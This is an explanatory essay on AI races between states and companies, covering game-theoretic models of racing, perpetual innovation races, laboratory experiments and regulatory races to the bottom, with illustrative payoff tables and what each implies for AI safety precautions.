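# AI arms races between great powers: models of racing and whether racing lowers safety

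## What an AI race is, and why racing might lower safety

An AI race is a competition between states or companies to build more capable artificial intelligence (AI) before their rivals do. Some competitors want profit or military strength, while others mainly want to keep a rival from getting there first. Racing might lower safety because testing a system, guarding it against theft and delaying a doubtful release all take time and money, so a competitor that skimps on them can move faster. If every competitor does this, they may all end up running risks that none would have chosen without rivals. Whether that happens depends on the details of the contest, and researchers disagree about what those details are for AI.

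### Three contests with one name

In an arms race, states build up weapons in response to one another. Only their relative strength matters, so two states can both spend heavily and end up no safer, and the race has no finish line. In an innovation race, which does have a finish line, competitors pay for research in the hope of winning a prize, such as a patent, that goes wholly or mostly to whoever finishes first. In a race to the bottom, rivals lower their precautions or standards in response to one another until all are worse off than if all had kept them. The phrase usually refers to governments that cut taxes or loosen rules to attract business. Dafoe (2018), in *AI Governance*, a research agenda from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, asks whether AI could start such a race. If governments tax profitable AI companies to retrain workers displaced by AI, the companies may move abroad,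 and countries may compete for them by repeatedly cutting taxes.

Competition in AI mixes all of these. The rivalry between the United States and China looks most like an arms race, while companies' competition for customers and the best model looks more like an innovation race. A government that weakened its AI rules to keep developers at home would be joining a race to the bottom. Writers often don't specify which contest they mean. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) has no shared definition, and its editors note that Colin Kahl and Jim Mitre have counted five races between the United States and China alone. Dafoe defines a technology race by the large gains that come from being ahead of others. Competitors in such a race have strong reason to sacrifice other things, including safety, for a better chance of coming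 first.

At the end of 2026, a few American companies lead the AI race. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, describes the frontier as largely a contest between Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, with xAI, Meta, Amazon and Nvidia also building models. China has dozens of developers, from start-ups such as DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Z.ai to giants such as Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent, and they compete as fiercely with one another as with the Americans. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* compares scores on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines many tests. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 is first with 65 points, and the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, has 47. The article puts China's lag at up to nine months. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* puts it at about six and a half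 months, and says the United States has roughly 16 times China's AI computing power. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* describes Chinese developers as racing to make other kinds of progress, partly because of industry constraints and partly because of Beijing's policy.

### The security dilemma

States can fall into an arms race that none of them wants. The political scientist Robert Jervis gave the standard account in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978). No authority stands above states to enforce their promises, and many of the things a state does to make itself safer make other states less safe, a problem known as the security dilemma. Jervis's example is the British navy before the First World War. Britain needed a fleet to keep its shipping lanes open, but a fleet of that size could also raid any coast and cut off any rival's trade and colonies. Germany had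 reason to fear it whatever the British intended, and when Germany built its own fleet, Britain had reason to fear invasion.

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) applies the argument to artificial superintelligence, meaning AI that vastly exceeds human performance at nearly all mental tasks. If such a system would let its owner defeat any other military, even one with nuclear weapons, a rival could see the project as a threat to its existence and attack the data centres before the system was finished. Katzke and Futerman take the assumption of military dominance from people who want the United States to race, without defending it themselves, to show that it also makes racing dangerous.

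Jervis uses two games to examine when states can escape the security dilemma. In the stag hunt, which comes from Rousseau, hunters catch a stag and eat well if they all stay at their posts. A hunter who leaves to chase a rabbit catches it but ruins the hunt for the rest. From best to worst, the outcomes for each hunter are everyone staying, chasing a rabbit while the others stay, everyone chasing rabbits, and staying while someone else leaves. The prisoner's dilemma swaps the top two outcomes, so each player does best by defecting while the other cooperates.

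The prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt have different payoffs, so different outcomes are stable. A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices from which no competitor gains by changing its own choice alone. If the players meet only once, the prisoner's dilemma has a single equilibrium, in which both defect even though both would prefer that neither did. The stag hunt has two equilibria, one in which everyone hunts the stag and one in which everyone chases rabbits. No hunter gains by chasing rabbits while the others hunt the stag, but a hunter who expects the others to chase rabbits does better to do the same.

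Decision-makers sometimes never consider restraint. In 1903 a British officer, W. G. Nicholson, compared three possible outcomes of railway building near the border between Persia and Afghanistan: only Britain builds, only Russia builds, or both build. He concluded that Britain should build. Jervis notes that Nicholson strongly biased the analysis by leaving out the case in which neither side built.

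### A two-player example

We can quantify this using three terms. Enmity, written *e*, is how bad a rival's safe success is for a competitor, from 0 (as good as its own) to 1 (as bad as a disaster). The term comes from a model of AI racing by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman. The safety cost is the speed or performance that a competitor gives up by taking precautions. A shared catastrophe is a disaster that harms every competitor, whoever causes it.

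The numbers in this example are illustrative. Two competitors each choose to race or to hold back and take precautions. Each values its own success at 1, its rival's success at 1 − *e*, and a disaster at 0. The chance of disaster is 0.4 if at least one competitor races and 0.1 if neither does. If there is no disaster, a lone racer always wins, and each side wins half the time if both race or neither does.

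When both sides hold back and *e* is 0.5, the probability of no disaster is 0.9. If there is none, each side gets 1 half the time and 0.5 half the time, an average of 0.75, so its expected payoff is 0.9 × 0.75 = 0.675. The other payoffs are calculated the same way.

| What a competitor does | Expected payoff | *e* = 0.5 | *e* = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holds back, as the rival does | 0.9 × (1 − *e*/2) | 0.675 | 0.54 |
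| Races alone | 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Races, as the rival does | 0.6 × (1 − *e*/2) | 0.45 | 0.36 |
| Holds back alone | 0.6 × (1 − *e*) | 0.30 | 0.12 |

At *e* = 0.5 this is a stag hunt. If the rival holds back, holding back gives a payoff of 0.675 and racing gives 0.60, so mutual restraint is stable. At *e* = 0.8 it is a prisoner's dilemma. Racing gives the higher payoff whatever the rival does, so both race and get 0.36 each, when they could have had 0.54 by both holding back. The game changes at *e* = 2/3, where holding back together gives the same payoff as racing alone (0.9 × (1 − *e*/2) = 0.6). The technology is equally dangerous in both games, which differ only in how much each competitor minds losing.

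Even below the line, holding back is the better choice only if a competitor is confident enough that its rival will do the same. At *e* = 0.5, holding back yields 0.075 more than racing if the rival also holds back and 0.15 less if the rival races, so the competitor must be at least two-thirds sure of the rival's restraint. At *e* = 0.2, about 22 per cent confidence is enough.

How much holding back alone lowers a competitor's chance of winning matters just as much. The example assumes the largest possible effect, since a competitor that holds back alone never wins. If a lone racer instead won only three times in four, the payoff from racing alone at *e* = 0.8 would drop from 0.60 to 0.48. That is below the 0.54 from holding back together, so mutual restraint would be stable again, even though the rivals dislike each other as much as before.

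### How much safety costs and how much winning pays

Dafoe argued in 2018 that competitors can probably reach safe AI without radical new institutions if precautions reduce performance only a little and small gains in performance bring little wealth or power. He thought the problem would be much harder, and might call for more extreme solutions, if precautions reduce performance a lot or if wealth and power depend heavily on performance, especially performance relative to others.

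*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), from the research organisation RAND, uses the same quantities to model two countries that each choose a baseline or an accelerated path to artificial general intelligence (AGI). It defines AGI as AI that can stand in for human thought on most or all tasks of economic or military importance. The first country to reach AGI gets *A*, the other gets *B*, and both lose *c* if either accelerates. A country that stays on the baseline while its rival accelerates arrives first with probability *x*, which is below one half. The game is a prisoner's dilemma if (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) is larger than *c*, and a coordination game much like the stag hunt if it is smaller. Here 0.5 − *x* is how much a country improves its chance of arriving first by accelerating alone, and *A* − *B* is how much more it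 gets by arriving first than second. Mutual acceleration is an equilibrium in both games, so a large shared loss makes restraint possible but not certain.

Some authors nevertheless disagree about which game describes AI. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of test scenarios for AI systems, treats capability races as a prisoner's dilemma and the adoption of safe practices as a stag hunt. Katzke and Futerman call the race to superintelligence a trust dilemma, in which states prefer mutual restraint and race only if they believe that others will. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 forum post by a philosophy teacher, supports their view with a simple calculation. If neither side builds superintelligence, both get 0. A side that builds it alone gains *W* if it keeps control and loses *D* if it does not, and the chance of losing control is *q*. Mutual restraint is stable when (1 − *q*)*W*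 is less than *qD*, which means that *q* exceeds *W*/(*W* + *D*). For someone who thinks losing control would be nine times as bad as winning would be good, that threshold is 10 per cent.

The post responds to the writer Hunter Ash, who holds that restraint cannot work unless the chance of doom is well above 50 per cent. This formula gives a threshold that high only if disaster is no worse than winning is good. Enmity does not affect the calculation, because a joint pause leaves no winner to fear. It matters in the example above because restraint there means a slower race that somebody still wins. Bitter rivals may therefore find it easier to agree to stop than to agree to go carefully, provided that each can check on the other. Ash also worries about a rival that builds in secret, and the post concedes that verification is the hard part.

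Researchers also disagree about whether speed is the danger. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Miles Brundage argues that fierce rivalry already leads companies to cut corners, and that the consequences will grow as AI systems become more capable. Sarah Kreps thinks the greater danger is a long, murky period before AGI in which states misjudge one another, and that a faster and more open race might shorten it. Her argument is more about war between states than precautions inside a laboratory, so both could be right.

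### Questions to ask of any race

A symmetrical example cannot show whether the leader or the follower takes more risk. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, give one side a head start. They find that in a range of cases the leader pauses, because it is likely to win anyway and fears catastrophe, while the follower races because it sees a small chance to overtake. Dafoe asks whether races are more dangerous when the lead is smaller, and cites a model by Johannes Hörner in which competition is most intense when the competitors are far apart.

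Dafoe sets out a range of views on the cost of safety precautions: perhaps 1 to 10 per cent of the cost of developing the system if safety is easy, 10 to 100 per cent if it is of medium difficulty, and more than 100 per cent if it is hard. But money may be the wrong measure. He also describes a problem that would be manageable with two years of work on a finished system and almost impossible without them, and time is the scarcest resource in a close race.

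A competitor's incentive to be careful depends on who bears the harm from an accident. A company whose product fails loses customers and faces lawsuits, so it has its own reason to be careful. Dafoe notes that a few such accidents may align incentives, if recoverable accidents come before any unrecoverable ones. In a shared catastrophe, the careful competitor suffers along with the reckless one, so its own care does not fully protect it, and the reckless one bears only part of the harm it causes.

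A country in a race may not know how dangerous a rival's lead would be. When American officials debated the hydrogen bomb, opponents of a crash programme thought the country had a wide enough margin of safety to survive a Soviet lead, while advocates, as Jervis recounts, thought such a lead would make catastrophe all but certain. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, found a similar uncertainty about AI in Washington. Several people told her that a larger lead over China would make them more comfortable with slowing down, but none could say how large it would have to be.

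## Hörner's perpetual race: when the leader and the follower work hardest

Economists have studied since the early 1980s how the size of a lead affects how competitors behave. Most of their models describe an innovation race between two firms. Whether the leader relaxes or the follower gives up depends heavily on whether the race has an end.

### Races with a finishing line

Harris and Vickers (1985), in *Perfect Equilibrium in a Model of a Race*, consider two players competing for an indivisible prize, which goes to the first to cross the finishing line. The winner often behaves exactly as it would without a rival, and when the rival does affect its behaviour, it does so only in the first stage of the race. Who wins depends on how much each player values the prize, how heavily each discounts the future, how efficiently each makes progress, and how far from the line each starts. A player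 who can work out from these factors that it will lose has little reason to put effort into the race.

Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues, in *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (1983), explain when a follower gives up. In their simplest model, a firm's chance of making the discovery at any moment depends on how long it has spent on research. Research loses money at first and pays off later. A firm working alone can expect a profit, but two firms that both kept going until one made the discovery would expect a loss.

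Under these conditions, even the smallest head start drives the other firm out. The firm that started earlier is the first to have enough experience to break even against an active rival. From then on it will stay in the race whatever happens, and the follower, which still expects a loss, has to quit. Both firms foresee this, so the follower drops out at the beginning. It does so even if its chance of making the discovery is almost as good as the leader's, because it cannot get ahead.

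The follower has a reason to stay in the race if it can leapfrog the leader. Fudenberg and colleagues show this by splitting the research into two stages, a preliminary invention and then a patentable design. Suppose, for illustration, that the patent is worth 100, second-stage research costs 10 a year and succeeds at a rate of 0.2 a year, and firms discount the future at 5 per cent a year. A firm alone in the second stage expects a payoff of (0.2 × 100 − 10)/(0.05 + 0.2) = 40. If both firms are in the second stage, each expects only 10/(0.05 + 0.4), or about 22.

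Suppose first-stage research costs 7 a year and also succeeds at a rate of 0.2. While both firms are in the first stage, each has a chance of having the second stage to itself, which is worth 0.2 × 40 = 8 a year. This is more than the research costs, so both keep working. Once one firm has the preliminary invention, the other can hope only to share the second stage. That chance is worth 0.2 × 22 = 4.4 a year, so the second firm quits because the research costs more than that.

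Secrecy can have the same effect. If firms learn of each other's research effort only after a delay, a follower can catch up before the leader responds. As the delay shrinks towards zero, the follower again drops out immediately.

### A race that never ends

*A Perpetual Race to Stay Ahead* (Hörner 2004) models two firms that innovate repeatedly. The state of the competition is the difference between their total numbers of innovations, so a firm with seven innovations against its rival's five is two steps ahead. The state moves up and down at random, with odds that depend on each firm's effort.

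Hörner looks for Markov perfect equilibria, in which each firm's effort depends only on the present state, here the size of the lead, and neither firm could do better from any state by changing its plan alone. The first condition means that a firm can't punish or reward its rival for past behavior. A firm two steps ahead behaves the same way whether it got there yesterday or years ago, and whether or not its rival has kept its promises. The second condition rules out empty threats, because a firm must be willing to carry out its plan in every situation that might arise.

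Models of this kind rest on an equation for the value of being in a given state. Cabral (2000), in *Increasing Dominance With No Efficiency Effect*, uses a version in which effort is fixed. With a cost of effort added, it has this general form:

*V*(*s*) = *p*(*s*) − *c*(*x*) + *δ*[*u* · *V*(*s* + 1) + *d* · *V*(*s* − 1) + (1 − *u* − *d*) · *V*(*s*)]

*V*(*s*) is the total a firm can expect to earn from now on when it leads by *s* steps. A negative *s* means it is behind. The firm earns a profit *p*(*s*) this period and pays *c*(*x*) for its effort *x*. The discount factor *δ*, which is below one, makes next period's payoffs count for less than this period's. Inside the brackets, *u* is the chance that the firm's lead grows by one step, and *d* is the chance that it shrinks by one. Otherwise the lead stays the same. The firm chooses the *x* that maximizes the right-hand side, given what its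 rival does.

If *x* and *y* are the chances that the firm and its rival innovate in this period, then *u* = *x*(1 − *y*) and *d* = *y*(1 − *x*). Raising *x* slightly brings a benefit, per unit of *x*, of

*δ*{(1 − *y*)[*V*(*s* + 1) − *V*(*s*)] + *y*[*V*(*s*) − *V*(*s* − 1)]}.

A firm's success moves it one step forward relative to its rival if the rival fails, and keeps it from falling back a step if the rival succeeds. The firm therefore works hardest where a single step makes the most difference to its future, and the equation does not imply that this happens at a tie.

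Hörner finds that firms invest in two situations. A firm that is far enough ahead invests to outstrip its rival and secure a lasting lead. A firm that is behind invests to regain the lead and to keep its rival from securing such a lead. Competition is therefore not, in general, fiercest when the firms are closest. In *Two Ways to the Top*, a later model of the same kind of race, Andrews (2016) describes the case in between, where a firm with a moderate lead has no urgent need to defend it or to discourage its rival.

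*Equilibrium and Efficiency in the Tug-of-War* (Konrad and Kovenock, 2005) gets a sharper result from a related model, in which two players fight a series of battles, each won by whoever spends more. In equilibrium, they concentrate their effort in at most two neighbouring states of the contest, where it tips one way or the other.

### A small example

A race with five states is enough to produce Hörner's pattern. The numbers here are illustrative, not his. Two firms share a market worth 10 a period. Each gets 5 unless one is two steps ahead, the largest lead possible, in which case the leader takes all 10. In each period a firm either rests or pays 8 for an even chance of advancing one step. The discount factor is 0.9.

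Suppose both firms expect a fight whenever one is a single step ahead. The table gives the value of each position and the benefit of working there. A firm works if the benefit is more than the cost of 8.

| Firm's position | Value if both expect a fight | Benefit of working | Value if both expect the follower to quit | Benefit of working |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two ahead | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| One ahead | 55.9 | 11.3 | 76.4 | 10.6 |
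| Level | 50 | 2.7 | 29.5 | 15.1 |
| One behind | 15 | 11.3 | 9.1 | 6.6 |
| Two behind | 0 | 6.8 | 0 | 4.1 |

When both firms expect a one-step lead to start an expensive fight, they rest at a tie. The lead is then worth only 55.9, compared with 50 for staying level, and an even chance of that 5.9 gain, discounted by 0.9, is worth 2.7. When one firm is a step ahead, both work, because the leader is close to taking the whole market and the follower is close to losing it. At two steps, the follower gives up and the leader can rest.

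The last two columns describe a second equilibrium of the same game. If both firms expect the follower to quit after falling one step behind, a single step nearly decides the contest. Both work hard at a tie, and the one that gets ahead goes on alone to take the market. The technology, costs and profits are the same in both equilibria, so a change in what the firms expect of each other is enough to move the fiercest competition from a one-step gap to a tie.

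When the leader and the follower work hardest can also depend on how a model assumes research works. In the 2023 paper *Competition Innovation and the Effect of Knowledge Accumulation*, the leader's effort rises with its lead if firms do not learn from past research, because the leader wants to avoid competition later. If firms do build up knowledge, the leader eases off as it gets further ahead, and the follower can catch up. Andrews assumes that a follower can overtake in one leap and that its costs rise as it falls behind, and finds that effort is highest when the gap is small. This literature therefore has no general answer to whether a bigger lead makes the leader relax.

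### What people do in the laboratory

Breitmoser, Tan and Zizzo (2010), in *Understanding perpetual R&D races*, tested whether people respond to the details on which these predictions depend. Participants played races with no fixed end, uncertain progress and repeated prizes. In theory, small changes to the parameters determine whether the rivals keep competing or one settles into a lasting lead with less research overall. The players reacted to those changes much less than predicted. According to the 2006 working paper on the experiment, races tended towards an entrenched leader in three of the four versions of the game. Players invested most when they were close together, and on average they invested too much.

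Breitmoser and colleagues explain the results with a quantal response model, which keeps the assumption that players look only at the present state but lets them make mistakes. Players choose better options more often than worse ones, but they don't always choose the best. This model fits the data well. An equilibrium prediction of the exact lead at which a competitor will ease up is a weak guide to policy, because it no longer holds when people make ordinary mistakes.

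In *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity*, Kassab and Xie (2025) had 94 people play 470 races in pairs, each to a fixed target. The first player to collect 16 points won a prize of 20, and players who tied shared it. In each round a player could invest nothing, buy one point for 0.2, or buy two points for 0.8. If both players invested, each also got a free extra point, which represented what firms learn from each other's research. Long races started near zero points and short ones near eight.

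In equilibrium, level players both buy two points in every round. If one player is at least two points ahead, the leader buys one point each round and the follower stops investing. If the gap is one point, both choose at random between options. Two players who start at zero reach the target together after six rounds and earn 10 − 6 × 0.8 = 5.2 each. Their combined 10.4 is less than the 16.8 they could have earned by competing less. If one starts two points ahead, the follower doesn't invest and the pair loses nothing to competition.

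| Position at the start of a round | Equilibrium effort | Average effort, long races | Average effort, short races |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level | 2 | 1.65 | 1.76 |
| Leader | 1 (two or more points ahead) | 1.47 | 1.54 |
| Follower | 0 (two or more points behind) | 0.84 | 0.96 |

As predicted, players put in the most effort when tied, less when leading and the least when following. But the amounts differed from the prediction, as followers who should have stopped kept spending and leaders spent more than they needed to. The extra spending did followers little good, since about 95 per cent of the players who started as leaders won.

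Players also invested more after a round in which both had received the free point, and the link was strongest among followers. Kassab and Xie treat this as an incentive effect. But a player received the free point only by investing in that round, so the link may partly reflect some players' habit of investing.

Neither experiment found Hörner's pattern, but only the one by Breitmoser and colleagues tested an endless race. In Kassab and Xie's game, effort should in theory be greatest when the players are tied. Their players earned about 29 Canadian dollars on average, including the show-up fee. A company with billions at stake would presumably think harder about its position, but it might still overspend when a rival is close.

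Kassab and Xie also describe an earlier experiment by Silipo, who let players choose whether to do their research jointly. Players who started level were more likely to cooperate than those who started apart, but they tended to stop cooperating as they neared the finish. This is discouraging for rivals who hope to agree on restraint, because they would need the agreement most in the last stretch.

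### Followers who try another method

So far competitors have chosen only how hard to work, but a follower can also choose a different method from the leader's. Cabral gives each of two players a fixed research budget and a choice of two methods. If both use the same method, they succeed or fail together and the lead doesn't change. If they use different methods, their results are independent and the lead can change.

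The leader would lose more by being caught than it would gain from another step, so it wants to use the same method as the follower. The follower wants to use a different method, because it would gain more by catching up than it would lose by dropping back. When the methods are equally good, each player picks one at random. When one is slightly better, the leader picks it more often and the follower picks the worse one more often. The follower accepts a lower chance of success to get a result that differs from the leader's, and on average it falls further behind.

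The result does not hold if one method is much better than the other, because both players then use it. Cabral also thinks the result depends heavily on there being only two players. He compares the problem to a sailing race, where the leader can protect its position against one other boat by copying whatever that boat does, but cannot copy every boat in a fleet.

Andrews derives a similar choice from costs. In his model, the standard method gets more expensive for a follower as the gap grows, because it has more of the leader's knowledge and equipment to reproduce. An unconventional method is less likely to work but costs the same however far behind the follower is. The follower switches to it once the gap is large enough. Andrews's example is Bednorz and Müller, who discovered a new superconductor at IBM's Zurich laboratory in the 1980s. Most of the field expected progress to come from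 organic compounds, in which neither man was an expert. The two men instead tried perovskites, a family of metal oxides, and beat the previous temperature record by a wide margin.

The option of a long shot also affects firms that are not using it. When Andrews makes this unconventional method cheaper, both firms work less hard while they are close together, because falling far behind is less bad and a big lead is less profitable.

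In both models, a failed gamble hurts only the firm that made it. A follower that cuts corners on safety also risks harming other people, and Stafford, Trager and Dafoe's model, discussed later, covers that case.

### How well this describes AI

Competition between AI developers looks more like Hörner's race than like a race for a patent. Developers release one model after another. The lead has often passed between the top American companies, and a company that loses it can regain it with its next model. There is also no agreed finishing line, because researchers define artificial general intelligence in different ways and a company could meet most of those definitions without putting its rivals out of business. The draft paper *The Power Game* (2026) models two AI laboratories in much this way, with payoffs that depend on the capability gap between them.

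If Hörner's result carries over to AI races, a larger lead will not reliably make the leader slow down. It may make the leader work harder, if the leader thinks a little more effort would put it out of reach for good. In the small example above, the leader works when it is one step ahead and rests when it is two steps ahead, and it knows exactly how large a lead is safe. A government that doesn't know this may keep racing after its lead is safe, and Qian found people in Washington who could not name a lead they would be comfortable with.

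The patent models better fit the view of people who expect superintelligence to bring military dominance, because they do believe the race has a finishing line. Judging by those models, a follower as short of computing power as China should give up unless it has some hope of getting ahead. China's developers have not given up, perhaps because they hope to leapfrog through a new method or think they can gain ground before the Americans notice. Or they may find second place profitable enough, since a company can still sell the second-best AI model, whereas the loser of a patent race gets nothing.

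The work on followers' methods may help explain why Chinese developers pursue the other kinds of progress that Brookings describes. Where they do so because of constraints on the industry, Andrews's account, in which the standard method has become too expensive, fits better than Cabral's, in which the follower wants to be different for its own sake. Neither model includes a government or more than two competitors.

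The largest gap in Hörner's model for the question of safety is that it has only one kind of effort. It can predict when rivals will work hardest, but not whether they will take fewer precautions when they do. A developer can work harder by hiring more researchers or buying more chips without dropping any tests, and it can put some of that effort into making its systems safer. It can also cut its tests without spending more.

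Hörner's model also leaves out the possibility that something one firm builds could ruin both. The leader's only cost of pressing on to secure its position is the money it spends. If each advance in AI also carried some chance of a shared catastrophe, the leader would have to weigh a lasting lead against the risk of destroying what it had won, and the follower would have a reason to want the leader to be careful.

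## Kahler's races to the bottom: competition between governments over standards

Hörner's firms compete by spending money on research. Governments can also compete by loosening the rules that companies have to follow, and in doing so they give up the precautions themselves. Miles Kahler examined this kind of competition in *Modeling races to the bottom* in the late 1990s, when many scholars feared that global trade and investment would weaken national rules.

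Williams (2004), in *Globalization and the Dynamics of Regulatory Change*, credits Kahler with two conditions for governments to compete over standards. First, companies must be able to move and must care how rules differ from place to place. Second, governments must want to attract those companies and must respond to the rules other governments choose. A government can't attract companies by undercutting its neighbours if companies can't move, and if governments ignore one another, one may relax its rules but the others won't follow.

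### How the race works

Radaelli, in *The Puzzle of Regulatory Competition*, sets out the usual sequence of a race to the bottom. One country lowers its standards to attract capital and highly skilled workers. Other countries lose business, tax revenue and skilled people, so they lower their own standards. The result is a prisoner's dilemma. Scharpf, in *Globalization*, argues that countries have little choice but to join in, because they depend on investors who can avoid rules they dislike.

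In an example with illustrative numbers, a state's incentive to drop a safety rule depends heavily on whether factories can move. Two states each have a strict safety rule and factories worth 5 to their residents. Dropping the rule would make production cheaper, a benefit of 4 to the residents, but accidents would do them 6 in harm, for a net loss of 2. A state that drops the rule while the other keeps it also attracts some of the other's factories.

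| What a state does | 60% of factories would move | 20% would move | 60% would move, and accidents cost only 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps the rule, as the other does | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Drops it alone | 6 | 4 | 9 |
| Drops it, as the other does | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Keeps it alone | 2 | 4 | 2 |

If 60 per cent of the factories would move, each state does better by dropping the rule whatever the other does, so both drop it and each gets 3 instead of 5. If only 20 per cent would move, a state that drops the rule gains 1 from new factories and loses 2 from the change in safety, so both keep it. A state benefits from dropping the rule only when the factories it attracts are worth more than the net harm to its own residents.

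Political losses count in the same way as harm. Suppose that 60 per cent of the factories would move, but a government that dropped the rule would also lose votes worth 1.5 to it. Including the harm, it would give up 3.5 to gain 3, so it would keep the rule.

Competition can also stop standards from rising. *The Race to Laxity and the Race to Undesirability* (Swire, 1996) gives the example of child labour in the early twentieth century. States in the industrial North were slow to restrict it because they feared that factories would move to the South, where child labour was still legal. The solution was a federal minimum standard, which the Supreme Court upheld in 1941.

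### When looser rules are better

In the last column of the table, the rule costs more than it saves, so both states drop it and are better off. Swire therefore separates two questions that the phrase "race to the bottom" combines. The first is whether competition makes rules looser or stricter, which he describes as a race to laxity or strictness. The second is whether the result is better or worse, which he describes as a race to desirability or undesirability.

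The distinction matters in the debate over American company law, where both sides agreed that competition between states had loosened the rules and disagreed only about whether shareholders had suffered. New Jersey and Delaware had loosened their rules on company charters, and companies chose to incorporate where the law was least restrictive. In 1974 the law professor William Cary condemned this as a race that helped managers at the expense of shareholders, and called for federal minimum standards. Ralph Winter replied that managers who chose a state with bad rules would find it harder to raise capital, or would see their share price fall until somebody took over the company.

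Richard Revesz made an argument like Winter's about pollution. He relied on a model by Wallace Oates and Robert Schwab, which Saleska and Engel (1998), who criticize his conclusion, explain in *Facts Are Stubborn Things*. In the model, a jurisdiction that allows more pollution attracts more capital, which raises wages but makes the environment worse. For example, if loosening the pollution limit by one notch adds 3 to wages and does 2 worth of harm to residents through dirtier air, the jurisdiction should loosen it. If the next notch would add 2 and do 3 worth of harm, it should stop. A government that serves its residents will stop at the right point without a federal minimum, even though it is competing for capital.

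Revesz's model assumes an ideally competitive market, in which no single jurisdiction's choice matters much to the others, so no prisoner's dilemma arises. Saleska and Engel object that Revesz gave no reason to prefer his model to the prisoner's dilemma, and that economists developed game theory for markets with few players, where each has to consider how the others will respond. The market for advanced AI looks more like this kind of market, because only a few companies build the most capable systems and losing one would matter a great deal to the government concerned.

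Swire accepts that Revesz's conclusion follows from his assumptions, but challenges three of them: that officials measure the costs and benefits of each rule perfectly and at once, that pollution stays inside the state that allowed it, and that officials do what their citizens want. In practice, Swire expects officials to protect the environment much less than citizens would like. The same political failure can also make rules too strict, as when neighbours block a facility whose total benefits exceed its costs.

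For AI, the first two assumptions are especially doubtful. Nobody can yet reliably estimate how much a given safety test lowers the chance of disaster, so a government can't know when it has loosened its rules too far. A catastrophe could also harm people in other countries, and a government that served only its own citizens would ignore that harm. Revesz's argument is stronger for AI rules that deal with local and familiar harms.

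### What keeps standards up

Companies threaten to move far more often than they do. Moving is expensive, and they care about much besides regulation. Radaelli lists labour costs, access to markets, an established industrial base and local opposition to new plants among the things that affect where companies build. Williams adds that companies value public services and stable institutions, and often see regulation as a benefit.

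Large markets give governments even more power, because a company cannot credibly threaten to abandon millions of rich customers. The political scientist David Vogel used this to explain why standards sometimes rise across jurisdictions, a pattern he called the California effect. When a large, rich jurisdiction adopts a strict rule, foreign producers have to meet it to sell there. Their own governments may then raise standards to keep exporters' access to that market. Domestic companies that already comply have a reason to support stricter rules abroad, because these impose the same costs on their competitors. They often end up allied with campaigners who want the rules for other reasons.

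A multinational company may also find it cheaper to run all its operations to the strictest standard it faces than to run each to a different standard. Radaelli cites evidence that German and American companies use the same environmental standards in developing countries as at home. Swire, however, thinks the California effect applies to only a small part of environmental law.

Governments can also agree to stop undercutting one another. Williams describes work by Philipp Genschel and Thomas Plümper on when this succeeds. It helps if a fairly small group of states with similar interests can profit from cooperating among themselves, even if others refuse to join. The group grows if each new member makes joining more attractive to the rest, but cooperation is hard to sustain if each new member makes it more profitable to stay outside. A common AI safety rule might attract more members by creating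 a shared market with one set of tests, but a country that stayed out could gain more from speed as its rivals slowed down.

Domestic politics also affects how governments respond to competition. Radaelli reports that studies of welfare spending by Geoffrey Garrett and Duane Swank, and of tax reform by Mark Hallerberg and Scott Basinger, found that domestic institutions influenced the pace or direction of change. Two governments under the same pressure from investors may therefore choose different policies.

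### Whether governments really race

Scholars' views on the race to the bottom differ by field. Willborn (2014), in *Labor Law and the Race to the Bottom*, examined how articles published since 2001 treated the idea. About 85 per cent of the labour-law articles that discussed it accepted it, most of them uncritically, while 70 per cent of the economics and political science articles that mentioned it were sceptical. These figures don't show which side is right, but Willborn notes that the sceptical fields rely more on data.

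Radaelli's review of the research mostly supports the sceptics. Studies in several policy areas found that regulation is not a major influence on companies' choices, and that governments seldom keep lowering standards for long. Susanne Schmidt found very little sign that competition between national rules had caused the large changes in insurance and road haulage policy in France and Germany. She found this even though both countries belong to the European Union, where a race should be likely because companies that meet one member's rules can often sell in the others.

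John Braithwaite and Peter Drahos examined thirteen areas of business regulation and found that standards had risen in many, including bank safety, accounting, money laundering, workplace health and the environment. Governments had competed to deregulate in others, such as air transport, tariffs and telecommunications, and Radaelli thinks people were better off as a result. Williams reports that Braithwaite and Drahos also found that pressure to deregulate weakens when those involved believe they share one fate, as in nuclear safety and air safety. This gives some hope for AI, but only if governments and companies come to believe that an accident anywhere would hurt them all.

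In the introduction to *Globalization and Governance*, a book on how economic integration affects government, Kahler and Lake (2003) contrasted the fear of a race to the bottom with the opposite possibility, a race towards best practice. Governments had converged on openness to trade and investment, but the book's contributors found little pressure for them to converge on other policies.

The best evidence for a race comes from American environmental law. In *The Environmental Race to the Bottom, Revisited*, Konisky and Woods examined how states enforced federal rules on surface mining and air pollution over 35 years. If states fear losing industry, a state should relax its enforcement when its competitors are laxer, but have no similar reason to tighten it when they are stricter. Konisky and Woods found this asymmetry for both kinds of regulation, and for mining it was stronger under Republican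 presidents.

The asymmetry matters because states might copy one another for reasons other than competition. Officials who were only learning from their neighbours would presumably copy stricter enforcement as well as weaker enforcement. The study also shows a weakness in the usual remedy of a common standard. These states were already subject to federal standards, but they were responsible for much of the enforcement, and competition affected how strict it was. A common rule on AI could fail in the same way if each government inspected its own developers.

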